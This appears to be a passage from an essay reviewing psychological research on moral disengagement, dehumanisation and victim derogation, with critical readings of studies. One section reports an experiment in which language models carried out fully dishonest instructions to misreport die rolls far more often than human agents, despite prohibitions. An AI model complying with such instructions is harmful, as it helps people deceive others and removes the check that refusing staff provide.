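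The questionnaire's statements cause a similar difficulty. A man who sincerely thinks murderers forfeit their right to life is not setting aside his standard against killing, because that standard includes an exception for murderers. Opponents of the death penalty will think the exception is wrong, but Bandura's theory is about suspended standards, and the questionnaire doesn't distinguish those from mistaken ones. Neal and Cramer's *Moral Disengagement in Legal Judgments* has the same problem. It found that moral disengagement helped to link forensic psychologists' attitudes with their willingness to assess whether a prisoner is mentally fit to be executed. But a psychologist who believes in capital punishment would naturally accept the arguments for it.

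Execution procedures do not always protect the people who follow them. NPR (2022), the American public broadcaster, interviewed people whose work had required them to witness executions in 13 states, and none expressed support for the death penalty afterwards. They had often changed their minds because of its effect on staff rather than because they thought it unfair to the prisoner. People who regret such work may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so NPR's interviewees, like volunteers for an execution team, may not be typical. But Chiappetta and Johnson (2021), drawing on three earlier books and articles about execution teams, also concluded in *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars* that the procedure only partly shields officers from stress.

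### What the questionnaires measure

Most of the evidence for moral disengagement comes from questionnaires. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues gave one to 799 children aged 10 to 15 in a town near Rome for *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (1996). The children marked how far they agreed with 32 statements, four for each of eight mechanisms. One statement for euphemistic labelling was that taking someone's bicycle without permission is just "borrowing it". One for diffusion of responsibility was that a child who played only a minor role in a group's wrongdoing should not be blamed.

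Children who accepted more of these statements reported more delinquency. Among those in junior high school, the correlation was 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It fell to 0.27 when their mothers reported the delinquency. For aggression, the correlation was 0.36 using the children's own reports, 0.29 using their classmates' and only 0.06 using their teachers'. Part of the larger correlations probably arises because the same child filled in both questionnaires, and a child willing to admit to bad opinions may also be willing to admit to bad behaviour. The classmates' and mothers' reports suggest that this doesn't explain the whole relationship.

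Excuses about the act and the victim were most strongly related to delinquency (0.42 and 0.39). Excuses about responsibility had the weakest relationship (0.19), which makes it harder to use this scale to explain behavior in bureaucracies. Perhaps schoolchildren have little use for these excuses, since a boy who hits a classmate has no manager to blame.

The children's answers also tended to rise and fall together rather than separate into eight groups. This pattern may reflect one general readiness to accept excuses, but that common tendency accounted for only 16% of the variation. *Moral Disengagement*, a set of university lecture notes, reports that a later study of African American single-parent families also found a single factor. The eight mechanisms are a useful list of what people say, but the questionnaire gives little reason to think they are eight separate mental processes.

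In a meta-analysis that combined 27 samples, with 17,776 children and teenagers in total, Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel (2014) found an average correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression. This is a modest relationship, accounting for about 8% of the variation in aggression among young people. Ogunfowora and colleagues (2022) found in another meta-analysis that employees who score higher on moral disengagement also tend to behave worse at work.

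None of these correlations shows anyone disengaging. A child who agrees that it is all right to fight to protect your friends is expressing an opinion that many decent people share, which doesn't tell researchers what he was thinking the last time he hit someone. He may have hit first and found the excuse later, or he may come from a family that approves of fighting. Bandura and colleagues accept part of this criticism, warning that their causal conclusions need some caution because the study measured everything over a few days.

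They answer that experiments support the view that excuses lead to harm, because people behave more aggressively when researchers spread responsibility around or give the aggression a milder name. However, the same paper says that earlier laboratory studies had "presumed rather than assessed" the excuses that would link these conditions to the aggression. The experiments show that conditions change behaviour, and the questionnaires show that people who accept excuses behave worse. To connect the two findings, a researcher would have to measure the excuse as it makes the act possible. This is hard because asking someone how he is justifying himself may well stop him.

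One study compared Americans before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Moral disengagement and support for military force both rose, and in the statistical model the attacks raised support for force only by increasing disengagement. The slides for *Moral Disengagement* present this as a reply to the worry about self-selection among executioners, because nobody chose to be an American in September 2001 because of their views about force. The study does deal with self-selection, but the attacks also gave people a new reason to think that force was justified, and someone who changes his mind for that reason has not necessarily stopped applying his standards.

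### Letting a machine do the lying

Experiments on delegation avoid some of these problems because they measure what people do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 such experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and reported the result, and they earned more for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

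Other participants had a machine report for them. Some had to give it explicit rules, such as which number to report after a three, and about 75% of them stayed honest. Others only set a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, and more than 84% of them cheated. Participants who chose the data the machine would learn from also cheated more than those who had to write the rules. The results were similar whether people chose to delegate or the researchers required it.

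To cheat with explicit rules, a person has to write down the lie, such as "if the die shows three, report six." With the profit setting, she only has to choose more profit, and the machine works out what to report. This fits Bandura's claim that people behave worse when their own part is less clear to them. The researchers assigned people to the methods at random, so dishonest people choosing the profit setting can't explain the difference in cheating. But offering a setting for maximum profit may have seemed like permission to use it, so some participants may have thought they were playing the game as intended.

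In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, either for a language model or for another person. They did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to, but the models carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than the human agents did. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. Still, a compliant machine removes some of the risk a dishonest employer always faces with human staff, who may refuse.

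### Reasons for taking the job

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Of six considerations, respondents ranked pay highest and ethical concerns last. Nearly two thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

The survey compared each person's worries with the companies they had applied to. For example, people who disliked military work but had applied to a company with military contracts saw examples of those contracts and had to explain what they thought. Only 55% of people with such a conflict said they were now less likely to apply. Among those who would not change their decision, about a fifth said the salary and prestige outweighed their concerns. Another fifth or so wanted to look into it further or said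 it depended on the role, and a similar number said all large companies do such things or offered some other moral argument.

Several answers closely match mechanisms on Bandura's list. One respondent said another party was responsible, and another hoped for legislation. One wrote about products that damage mental health that "people need more self control", which blames the users. Some said they would object to developing weapons directly but not to a job elsewhere in the same company. Others argued that the company would hire someone else if they refused. The researchers classified 18% of respondents' explanations of their general views as moral disengagement.

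Respondents also underestimated how much people in their field cared. Among the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, but respondents expected only 1% of people in the field to feel the same. A student who believes almost nobody shares his worry will find it easier to set aside and harder to mention to a colleague.

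The sample was small, its members volunteered, and they gave their reasons after the survey had pointed out the conflict, so those reasons may have played no part in the decision to apply. Not all of the reasons were excuses. A person can reasonably think that building a company's payroll software differs from building its missiles. Somebody who badly needs the money also has a real reason to take the job. One respondent who was ready to accept "an internship from Satan" was worried about ending up homeless.

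Other respondents had no standard to set aside. Nearly half of the final-year students and recent graduates had no objection to military use of their work, and one said it would be an honour to serve the country that way, which is itself a moral view. By contrast, another respondent wrote that more money, and to an extent prestige, "means further compromised morals. Unfortunately". This person was prepared to do something they thought was wrong and offered no excuse for it.

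## Does seeing victims as less than human make it easier to harm them?

Dehumanisation is probably the best-known mechanism on Bandura's list. People think they owe more to a person than to an animal or an object, so someone who stops seeing his victims as fully human might hurt them without feeling he has broken any rule. The idea has spread well beyond psychology. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) opens with a remark by Adama Dieng, then the United Nations' special adviser on preventing genocide, that the Holocaust started with dehumanisation and not with the gas chambers.

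Psychologists have tested for fifty years whether seeing victims as less than human makes it easier to harm them, and they still disagree. Critics of the idea suspect that a killer who calls his victims rats is insulting them, much as an angry driver insults someone by calling him a pig, and doesn't literally believe they are less than human. The disagreement has lasted partly because the two sides often measure different things.

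### What counts as dehumanisation

Blatant dehumanisation means openly rating or describing a group as less than human. The usual measure is the Ascent of Man scale, which the psychologist Nour Kteily and colleagues introduced in 2015. Participants look at the popular picture of human evolution, in which five silhouettes progress from an ancestor on all fours to an upright human, and move a slider to show how "evolved" they think a group is. People in many countries place some nationalities only halfway along.

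*Supplemental Material for The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* describes another way to measure dehumanization. From a list of twenty words, participants choose the ten that best suit a group. Half of the words relate to animals, such as "mongrel" and "creature", and half relate to humans, such as "citizen".

*Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (Brennan, Enock and Over, 2024) defines three subtler forms of dehumanisation that researchers also study. Infrahumanisation means crediting outsiders with fewer of the emotions thought unique to humans. Psychologist Nick Haslam's dual model concerns character traits, and distinguishes seeing people as like animals from seeing them as like machines. The third form is failing to recognise that other people have minds.

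| Form | What participants judge | A dehumanising answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant dehumanisation | How evolved or how human a group is | They belong well short of the upright figure |
| Infrahumanisation | Which emotions a group feels | They feel less pride or melancholy than we do |
| Denial of human traits | A group's character | They are unrefined and irrational, or cold and shallow |
| Denial of mind | What a group can think and feel | They are less able to plan, suffer or love |

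People can call someone less than human and still see him as quite capable of thinking and planning. A prosecutor might call a murderer an animal, which is blatant dehumanisation, while insisting that he planned the crime for months and knew exactly what he was doing.

In studies that compare several forms of dehumanization, the blatant form has generally best predicted support for violence, according to Landry and colleagues. Subtler forms are more often associated with lesser harms, such as being less willing to help.

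### The overheard remark

*Disinhibition of Aggression Through Diffusion of Responsibility and Dehumanization of Victims* (Bandura, Underwood and Fromson, 1975) reports the classic experiment. Participants supervised groups of people who were supposedly making decisions in another room. When a group made a bad decision, the participant punished it with an electric shock and chose its strength.

Before giving any shocks, participants overheard a remark about the group through an intercom, apparently by accident. Some heard that its members were perceptive and understanding, others heard that they were an animalistic, rotten bunch, and a third set heard nothing about their character. Participants didn't know that the shocks were fake. They gave the strongest shocks to the groups described as animalistic and the weakest to those described as perceptive. They also gave stronger shocks when they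 shared responsibility for the level with other people, which fits Bandura's claims about diffusion of responsibility.

This experiment is better evidence than most later studies in one respect, because its participants thought they were hurting someone. Nearly all the newer studies ask people for opinions. But the assistant called the group "rotten" as well as "animalistic", and "rotten" is an insult on its own. Landry and colleagues point out that the remark presumably made participants dislike the group, and that dislike alone could explain the stronger shocks. To separate the effect of dislike from that of dehumanization, the experiment would have needed another group that the assistant insulted in purely human terms, for example as lazy cheats.

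### Why humiliate an animal?

After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, crowds in Vienna made Jews scrub the pavements on their hands and knees and stood around laughing. This treatment humiliates only someone who, unlike a rat, has a place in society and minds losing it, and the crowds presumably knew that.

Perpetrators often degrade their victims and blame them. They may put them on trial, or explain to them why they deserve what is happening. Someone who really saw his victims as vermin would have no reason to do any of this, because vermin can't be guilty or understand a reproach. The psychologist Paul Bloom, the philosopher Kate Manne, the genocide scholar Johannes Lang and the psychologist Harriet Over have all built arguments on observations of this kind. On this view, failing to see people as human should produce indifference to their suffering rather than a wish to cause it.

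Manne's example is Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in Isla Vista, California, in 2014. He said he was punishing women for ignoring him and "throwing themselves" at other men. Rodger knew that women could think, love and choose, and he was furious that they had not chosen him. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) uses the case to argue that seeing someone's humanity can cause rage as well as restrain it.

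Perpetrators do call their victims cockroaches and rats, but critics of the dehumanization theory answer that these words may only express hatred. Over points out that the same people also call their victims criminals and traitors, which only humans can be. Enock and Over (2023) found that when people hear a group described with animal slurs, they attribute unpleasant but human traits to it, such as corruption and arrogance.

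Landry and colleagues set out two main replies from defenders of the theory. One is that dehumanisation comes in degrees. Committed Nazis accepted that Jews belonged biologically to the human species, but believed they lacked moral qualities that a "true" human must have. The other is that seeing people as subhuman can make killing them seem necessary. If an enemy is depraved by nature, there is no point in negotiating with him or waiting for him to reform.

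Defenders also argue that dehumanisation and hatred can occur separately. Some European colonisers may have felt warmly towards indigenous peoples while believing they lacked a "rational soul". In a cross-national study, people in every sample felt colder towards outsiders than towards their own group, but in several samples they rated high-status outsiders as equally human or more so.

The critics seem right that humiliation requires a victim who can feel humiliated. But the perpetrator need not consider the victim his equal. A slave owner could exploit a slave's shame while thinking him a lower sort of person. If dehumanization comes in degrees, though, and a perpetrator can see his victims as human in some ways and subhuman in others, almost anything he does to them will fit the theory. A defender therefore has to say in advance which human quality perpetrators deny and what kind of harm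 should follow.

### Harming for money and harming as punishment

Rai and colleagues predicted that dehumanisation would increase instrumental violence, which is harm done as a means to something else, such as money, but not moral violence, which is harm done because the attacker thinks the victim deserves it. A mugger doesn't particularly want his victim to suffer, so ignoring the victim's feelings helps him. An avenger wants his victim to suffer and to understand why.

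The researchers defined dehumanisation as denying that someone has a human mind. Participants rated how capable the victims were of planning, feeling pain, loving and hating. Hating was included so that low ratings wouldn't simply reflect a low opinion of the victims.

The first experiment asked 187 people either about buying sweatshop goods and experimenting on animals, or about executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers. People who saw less mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more likely to approve of the first pair of practices, with a correlation of -0.39 between perceived humanity and approval. For the second pair, there was almost no correlation (-0.01). The two pairs are only roughly comparable, since buying a cheap shirt differs from an execution in many ways. Mice also aren't human, so "dehumanisation" is an odd term for a low opinion of a laboratory mouse's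 mind.

The second experiment addressed the first problem by covering only drone strikes. Half of the 101 participants considered strikes that killed innocent Iraqi civilians, and the other half considered strikes that killed Islamic State terrorists. Participants who saw the civilians as less human were more approving of the strikes that killed them (the correlation between perceived humanity and approval was -0.34). For the terrorists, there was no reliable relationship between the two (0.11). Both correlations are imprecise because each half had only about 50 people, but the difference between them was statistically significant.

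Neither experiment could show what caused what. In the third, Rai and colleagues asked 363 people to imagine that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some were to imagine earning $2 million for it, while others were told that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half of each group read only that he was a "man". The rest read that he was John, 29, with brown hair and brown eyes, ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure.

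On a seven-point scale, willingness to break the victim's thumb for money averaged 4.64 when he was described only as a "man" and 3.90 when he was described as John. When the reason was punishment, the averages were 4.04 for the "man" and 4.13 for John, so the description made no clear difference.

That is the pattern Rai and colleagues predicted, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. They claim that how a victim is described matters more when people harm for money than when they harm to punish, and the direct test of that difference gave a p-value of 0.086. If the description mattered equally in both cases, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 9% of the time, and psychologists normally want that figure below 5%. The punishment result was also too imprecise to rule out an effect of about 0.6 points in the same direction as the effect for money, which was 0.74 points.

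It's also debatable whether calling someone a "man" dehumanises him, since the word refers to a human being. John may have been safer simply because participants could picture him, and people often find it easier to hurt strangers who are anonymous.

The last two experiments tested the reverse, whether thinking about harming someone changes how human he seems. Participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or because he was evil and enjoyed making people suffer. Control groups read about the same stranger but did not imagine hurting him.

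Among 352 people, those who imagined hurting the stranger for money rated his humanity at 3.91 on a five-point scale, against 4.46 in the control group. Those who imagined punishing the evil stranger rated him slightly higher than their control group did, 3.98 against 3.78, though this difference could easily be chance. The difference between the effects of money and punishment was very clear in this study (p < 0.001). People may therefore see a victim as less human because they are thinking of exploiting him, so the earlier correlations could reflect influence in either direction.

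The control groups' ratings also give the other side some support. Participants who had only read that the stranger was evil rated him 3.78, well below the ordinary stranger's 4.46, so they did see an evil man as having less of a human mind. Imagining his punishment didn't lower the rating any further.

In the fifth experiment, with 362 people, the stranger was asleep, which makes people see less mind in him to start with. Imagining hurting him for money made no difference to how human people rated him (2.99 against 2.85), but imagining punishing him raised the rating from 2.98 to 3.60. Rai and colleagues suggest that people come to see enough of a mind in a victim for the punishment to mean something. A simpler explanation may be that people who imagined the pin probably also imagined the man waking up.

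### Which result has been repeated

In 2024 Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tried to replicate one finding from each of 26 papers and succeeded with 14, as they report in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. The finding from Rai and colleagues was one of the 14. FORRT's online atlas of replications also lists it as a success, in the entry *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*.

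The sample sizes show that Holzmeister and colleagues tried to replicate the difference between the bare "man" and John when money was at stake. The original result came from 182 people, half of the 363 in the thumb experiment. Holzmeister and colleagues recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the original. For this difference, they needed about 840 people, and they used 855. None of the original paper's other main results would have required close to that many.

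The replication almost certainly supports the claim that people are more willing to hurt a stranger for money when the stranger hasn't been described to them. Holzmeister and colleagues did not retest the punishment condition, or the difference between money and punishment that gives the original paper its title, so the replication does not confirm the claim that dehumanisation doesn't increase moral violence.

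### Missing traits or bad ones

When researchers measure dehumanisation through character traits, it can be hard to distinguish from a low opinion of someone. In an influential 2013 paper, Bastian and colleagues reported that people recommend harsher punishment for criminals whom they see as lacking human traits such as refinement and rationality. But all of those traits are desirable, so someone who calls a burglar unrefined, irrational and cold may be denying his humanity or may just think badly of him.

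Brennan and colleagues, who include Over, one of the critics above, first replicated the original pattern. In one study, 100 people read about violent criminals, and those who credited the criminals with fewer traits such as being civilised and rational wanted harsher punishment. The same was true of thieves in a second study.

The researchers then added unpleasant human traits, such as arrogant, bitter and spiteful. If seeing someone as human protects him, these traits should protect him too, because only humans can have them. Instead, the more arrogant and bitter participants thought the criminals were, the more harshly they wanted to punish them. Once the analysis included both good and bad traits, attributing human traits to criminals had no overall relationship with punishment.

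Two further studies, with 136 people each, tested whether descriptions of prisoners by their counsellors or fellow inmates changed decisions about parole. In the first study, agreement with parole averaged 77.8 out of 100 for prisoners described with desirable traits and 38.8 for those described with undesirable ones. Agreement was lower for prisoners described with uniquely human traits than for those described with traits that animals share (53.0 against 63.7). The second study compared human traits with traits that robots share. Desirability again made a large difference, but the researchers detected no effect of humanness.

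In the first study, the disadvantage of being described as human came from the undesirable descriptions. Prisoners described as corrupt, controlling, arrogant and bitter scored 27.9, while those described as uncultured, unrefined, unsophisticated and stupid scored 49.8. I would not conclude from this that being seen as human is dangerous.

A corrupt and controlling prisoner sounds more likely to cause trouble after release than an uncultured one. But the results still undermine trait questionnaires as evidence that seeing people as less human leads to punishing them, because undesirable character explains the answers better.

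### Dislike and dehumanisation in 120 studies

Landry and colleagues tested the critics' broader argument, that what researchers call dehumanisation is only intense dislike. They combined 120 studies, with 128,022 participants in total. Each study measured support for violence along with blatant dehumanisation, dislike or both. Support for violence correlated more strongly with dehumanisation (0.35) than with dislike (0.16). When the researchers used both to predict support for violence, dehumanisation still contributed (a coefficient of 0.30), but dislike added almost nothing (0.04).

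However, the gap between 0.35 and 0.16 exaggerates how much more strongly dehumanisation is linked to support for violence than dislike is. In 63% of the results for dislike, researchers had measured only general negative feeling, typically by asking how warm or cold people felt towards a group. Those measures had a correlation of just 0.09 with support for violence. The correlation was 0.25 for intense emotions such as anger and hatred, and 0.33 for prejudiced attitudes, practically the same as for dehumanisation. Landry and colleagues acknowledge that ratings of warmth are a weak test of the critics' view, which was about hatred and contempt.

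The other side of the comparison has a similar problem. The *Supplemental Material for The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* reports that about a third of the dehumanisation results came from measures that included animal-like traits, such as "savage" and "barbaric". Those words are also ordinary insults, which is the problem Brennan and colleagues found with trait questionnaires. However, dehumanisation correlated about as strongly with support for violence whether researchers used the Ascent of Man scale or another measure, so these items probably don't account for the result.

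The team also supplied 41 of the datasets from its own earlier work, mostly unpublished. Including unpublished studies helps guard against counting only successful ones, but here it also means that one group of researchers produced much of the evidence. The results held when the team removed its unpublished data. A more serious limitation is that 97% of the effects came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, where few people were living through the kind of conflict the theory is meant to explain.

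### Surveys in four conflicts

Landry and colleagues surveyed 3,773 people in seven samples. Russians and Ukrainians rated each other in late 2023, during the war. Israelis and Palestinians rated each other in November 2023, a month after the Hamas attack of 7 October and during Israel's bombing of Gaza. Indian Hindus and Muslims rated each other in March 2024. Americans rated Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists and paedophiles.

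The researchers asked Israelis and Palestinians how far they agreed with statements such as "We should kill all" members of the other group. They asked Russians and Ukrainians about executing prisoners and bombing cities. This time they also measured anger, contempt, disgust and hatred, and asked whether participants saw the other side as immoral or stupid.

Dehumanisation predicted support for violence in every sample, even after the analysis took account of all these forms of dislike. The coefficient was largest among Ukrainians (0.40) and smallest among Hindus (0.14), and the figure for all the samples together was 0.31. In 69% of the comparisons dehumanisation was a stronger predictor than the alternative, and in the rest there was no significant difference. This is much better evidence against the "just dislike" view than the earlier studies provided. (The Palestinian results need some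 caution, because 83% of the people who started that survey didn't finish it.)

The researchers also asked people whether they meant their ratings literally or metaphorically. The question went to everyone outside the Palestinian sample who had rated the other group at 70 or below on a 100-point scale of humanity. Of these 1,180 people, 59% said literally, ranging from 42% of the Russians to 67% of the Ukrainians. They also supported violence more, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, than people who gave similar ratings and disliked the other group about as much but said they meant it metaphorically.

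So the critics can't be right that everyone who talks this way is speaking figuratively. But participants who chose the literal option were agreeing that they believed the group was truly less than human "in some sense". People with very different beliefs could honestly choose that option, such as a Ukrainian who thinks that soldiers who torture prisoners have lost their humanity and someone who thinks Russians are a lower species. And 41% said they were expressing some other attitude, which is a lot of people for a measure of dehumanisation to misclassify.

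### An attempt to change people's minds

Landry and colleagues ran an experiment on 753 Americans to test whether dehumanisation causes support for violence. About half read an article about Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders to advance in Ukraine or regretted the invasion, and watched videos of soldiers expressing guilt. The others saw no article or videos.

People who saw the material rated Russian soldiers as more human. They were also less supportive of Ukrainians committing war crimes against those soldiers, by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale. Their dislike fell too, but the change in dehumanisation accounted for more of the drop in support for war crimes than any measure of dislike did.

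This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reduce support for atrocities, but it is less conclusive as evidence about causes. The researchers randomly decided who saw the videos, but they could not change dehumanisation separately from everything else the videos conveyed. A viewer who learns that some soldiers are ashamed of the invasion may decide they don't deserve to be shot, and then rate them as more human because that seems to follow. Landry and colleagues accept that their analysis cannot rule out a different order of events, though they think it unlikely.

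They also measured support for violence, not violence itself, as they acknowledge. Agreeing with a statement in an online survey is easy. Most people who strongly agree with a statement supporting an execution will never be near one, and someone who has to carry it out may find that he can't. Survey answers are more directly relevant to voters and taxpayers, whose only contribution may be their approval.

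### The same word for different things

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of dehumanisation. Suppose a Ukrainian rates Russian soldiers at 20 out of 100 on the Ascent of Man scale, but also thinks they plan their attacks carefully and feel pain like anyone else. Landry and colleagues would say she dehumanises them severely, while by Rai and colleagues' measure she barely does. If she also wants the soldiers punished, her answers support both papers.

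Landry and colleagues say that scholars who study blatant dehumanisation tend to conclude that it is crucial to violence, while those who study the denial of minds tend to conclude that it matters little. When Fincher and colleagues criticised the 2017 experiments for using too narrow a definition, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) answered in *Reply to Fincher et al* that their precision was "a feature of our research, not a bug". That is fair, but because the definition was narrow, their experiments don't show that blatant dehumanisation has no part in moral violence.

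It remains unclear what people mean when they put an enemy near the bottom of the scale. Landry and colleagues asked participants to explain their answers. Those who said they meant their answers literally were more likely to describe the other group as inherently depraved, and they used more words connected with impurity. This suggests that for many of them "less than human" is partly a moral judgment. If so, blatant dehumanisation may be less a way for people to stop applying their moral standards, as Bandura described, than a belief that the victims are evil and someone ought to deal with them.

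Someone who doesn't think of his victims as having minds may feel little about them, while someone who thinks they are depraved can feel that he is doing good by harming them.

Indifference seems more useful than hatred for explaining contributors who never meet a victim. In *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them*, a Behavioral Scientist article about the 2017 experiments, the researchers say that dehumanisation may not make a white supremacist kill but does let other people stand aside. In the original paper, they suggest that comparing Jews to rats may mainly have reduced the German public's sympathy rather than fuelled Nazi officials' hatred. That would fit a railway clerk who had nothing against the passengers and gave them little thought. However, this is still a guess about Germans in the 1940s, based on experiments in which Americans imagined breaking someone's thumb.

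## Do people come to see those they have harmed as less human?

In Rai and colleagues' experiments, people who imagined hurting a stranger for money then rated him as less human. If real harm has the same effect, a low opinion of the victim could result from harm as well as cause it. A person who feels guilty about harming someone might think less of the victim to ease the guilt. For example, a landlord who evicts a family he liked may later decide that they had always been dirty and noisy.

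### Running down the victim

Psychologists began testing this idea around 1960 and called the effect victim derogation. Davis and Jones (1960) had students read another student an insulting assessment of him. Some had chosen to do it and others had not, and some expected to meet him afterwards and explain that they hadn't meant it. Students lowered their opinion of him most when they had chosen to insult him and did not expect a chance to take it back. Davis and Jones had reasoned that someone who could have acted differently should feel more dissonance.

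The psychologist David Glass (1964) used invented personality reports to raise or lower people's opinion of themselves, then had them give another person what they thought were electric shocks. Those who thought well of themselves and had chosen to give the shocks came to like the victim less. This suggests that people think less of a victim to protect their moral self-image, since those with the best opinion of themselves had the most to protect. Greenwald and Ronis (1978) observed in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance* that recent versions of dissonance theory were likewise more about preserving self-esteem than keeping beliefs consistent.

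However, people also think less of victims they have not hurt. Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons (1966) had students watch a woman who seemed to be receiving painful shocks. When the students could vote to end her suffering, they thought better of her than when they believed it would continue. Lerner proposed that people want to believe in a just world, where everyone gets what they deserve, and that an innocent victim they can't help threatens that belief. The students had not given the shocks, though they may have felt guilty about sitting and watching.

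These experiments were small by today's standards, and they measured how likeable or attractive the victim seemed. Someone can come to dislike a colleague he got fired without doubting that the colleague is fully human.

### When one's own group did the killing

*Not quite human* (Castano and Giner-Sorolla, 2006) tested directly for infrahumanisation, a subtle form of dehumanisation that concerns emotions. In one study, participants read a story in which humans either were or were not responsible for killing many aliens, then rated how far the aliens felt each of 59 emotions. Participants credited the aliens with less of the uniquely human emotions when humans were responsible. The pattern was broadly the same when British people rated Indigenous Australians and white Americans rated Native Americans.

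Knowing that many of the victims had died was not enough to produce the effect. Participants had to think that their own group was responsible, which fits the idea that infrahumanisation relieves guilt. But infrahumanisation was unrelated to how much collective guilt participants felt, and that is awkward for the same idea. If denying the victims' finer feelings eases guilt, the people who did it most should have felt less guilty. (The guiltiest people may also have had the strongest reason to do it, in which case the two tendencies could cancel out.)

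Cehajic, Brown and Gonzalez (2009), in *What do I care?*, ran similar experiments with 124 non-indigenous Chileans and with Serbian teenagers, who rated Bosnian Muslims after being reminded of the genocide of the 1990s. They reported that the reminders raised empathy by making people feel responsible, but also lowered it by making the victims seem less human.

Researchers regularly cite these two papers as evidence that infrahumanisation follows harm, but Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* that the statistics are weak. The theory predicts that responsibility will reduce uniquely human emotions, such as hope and remorse, more than emotions that animals share, such as joy and fear. The direct test of this just missed significance in Castano and Giner-Sorolla's first study (p < 0.06), reached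 it in their second, and was not significant in either of Cehajic and colleagues' studies (p = 0.08 and 0.83). Both teams still compared individual groups and reported the differences they had predicted. Several samples were also small groups of psychology students, and the Serbian teenagers all came from one school.

### Lagos and the garment workers

Three larger, preregistered studies followed from Brennan's team, which includes some of the critics who showed that undesirable traits explain punishment better than missing human ones. In the first, 252 British adults read about Lagos, Nigeria. A third read about the damage climate change does there and how much people in the UK contribute to it. Another third read about the same damage, attributed to multinational oil companies. The rest read about life in Lagos with no mention of harm.

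The first text made people feel more responsible. Those who read it rated UK citizens' responsibility at 63.2 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 44.2 among those who read about the oil companies. Participants then rated how much residents of Lagos typically feel each of the 16 emotions that Cehajic and colleagues had used.

| Emotions | UK residents responsible | Oil companies responsible | No harm mentioned |
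|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and uniquely human (hope, love) | 53.9 | 50.7 | 64.8 |
| Unpleasant and uniquely human (guilt, shame) | 43.6 | 44.8 | 34.1 |
| Pleasant and shared with animals (joy, pleasure) | 52.4 | 48.9 | 64.3 |
| Unpleasant and shared with animals (fear, sadness) | 67.7 | 67.7 | 43.1 |

The first two rows are practically the same in the first and second columns, but they should be lower in the first if feeling responsible leads to infrahumanisation. Reading about harm did change the ratings, whoever was to blame. People who read about it thought residents of Lagos felt worse, and gave higher ratings to unpleasant emotions whether or not animals share them.

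The increase was larger for fear and sadness than for guilt and shame. A flood gives victims more reason to feel afraid than guilty, so this difference does not necessarily mean that they were dehumanised, or seen as more like animals.

The second study also had 252 participants, who read about workers in the factories that supply cheap fashion. Some texts stressed British shoppers' demand for the clothes, and others stressed company directors who put profit before safety. As in the first study, the text about shoppers made people feel more responsible (69.1 against 55.9) but made no reliable difference to the emotions they attributed to the workers. Ratings of the workers' unpleasant, uniquely human emotions were 50.2 and 49.4.

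Brennan and colleagues worried that 16 emotions might be too few to detect a subtle effect, so in their third study, again about residents of Lagos, they asked another 252 people about 64 emotions, which was closer to Castano and Giner-Sorolla's method. Participants first judged how uniquely human each emotion was. In every group, the more uniquely human they thought an emotion, the less they attributed it to residents of Lagos. This tendency was no stronger among people who had read about British responsibility (a slope of -0.13) than among those who had read about the oil companies (-0.20). It may not be infrahumanisation, because nobody asked participants how far British people feel the same emotions.

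These results are better evidence than the earlier ones, though they don't rule the effect out. In the first two studies, the ratings of unpleasant human emotions were five to six times more likely if responsibility made no difference than if it did. The ratings of pleasant human emotions were only about two and a half times more likely. The researchers measured responsibility, not guilt, so some participants may have accepted that Britain was to blame without feeling bad about it. Others may have exaggerated the victims' distress to seem sympathetic. Brennan and colleagues claim only that this form of dehumanisation follows harm less often than psychologists assume, and accept that killers sometimes call their victims less than human.

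### What killers in Rwanda said

In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of Action at the Micro Level of Genocide*, Luft (2015) argues that 31 Hutu men who killed during the Rwandan genocide mostly came to see the Tutsi as less human after they had started killing. Many scholars hold that propaganda had dehumanised the Tutsi before the killing began. Luft analysed interviews that other researchers had conducted with the men, and checked them against human rights reports and trial records.

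Early on, many of the killers still treated Tutsi as individuals. One man asked a local official to spare his parents-in-law and, as a condition, was put at the front of an attack. Others saved their friends by agreeing to kill other people on a list. Jean-Baptiste, whose wife was Tutsi, said a crowd told him to kill a man if he wanted her to live. He struck one blow with a machete and jumped back when he saw the blood. Later, he said, "we got used to killing without so much dodging around". At first the leaders fined men who stayed away, but after a while nobody needed fines or orders.

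Another killer, Ignace, said the Tutsi "had become people to throw away, so to speak", and that the killers had changed too. Luft concludes that dehumanisation grew out of repeated killing. In Brennan and colleagues' summary, Luft argues more broadly that dehumanising talk may also make continuing violence seem normal and ease the guilt of people who have already killed. On this view, a man who calls his victims cockroaches at a roadblock is partly reassuring himself and the men beside him.

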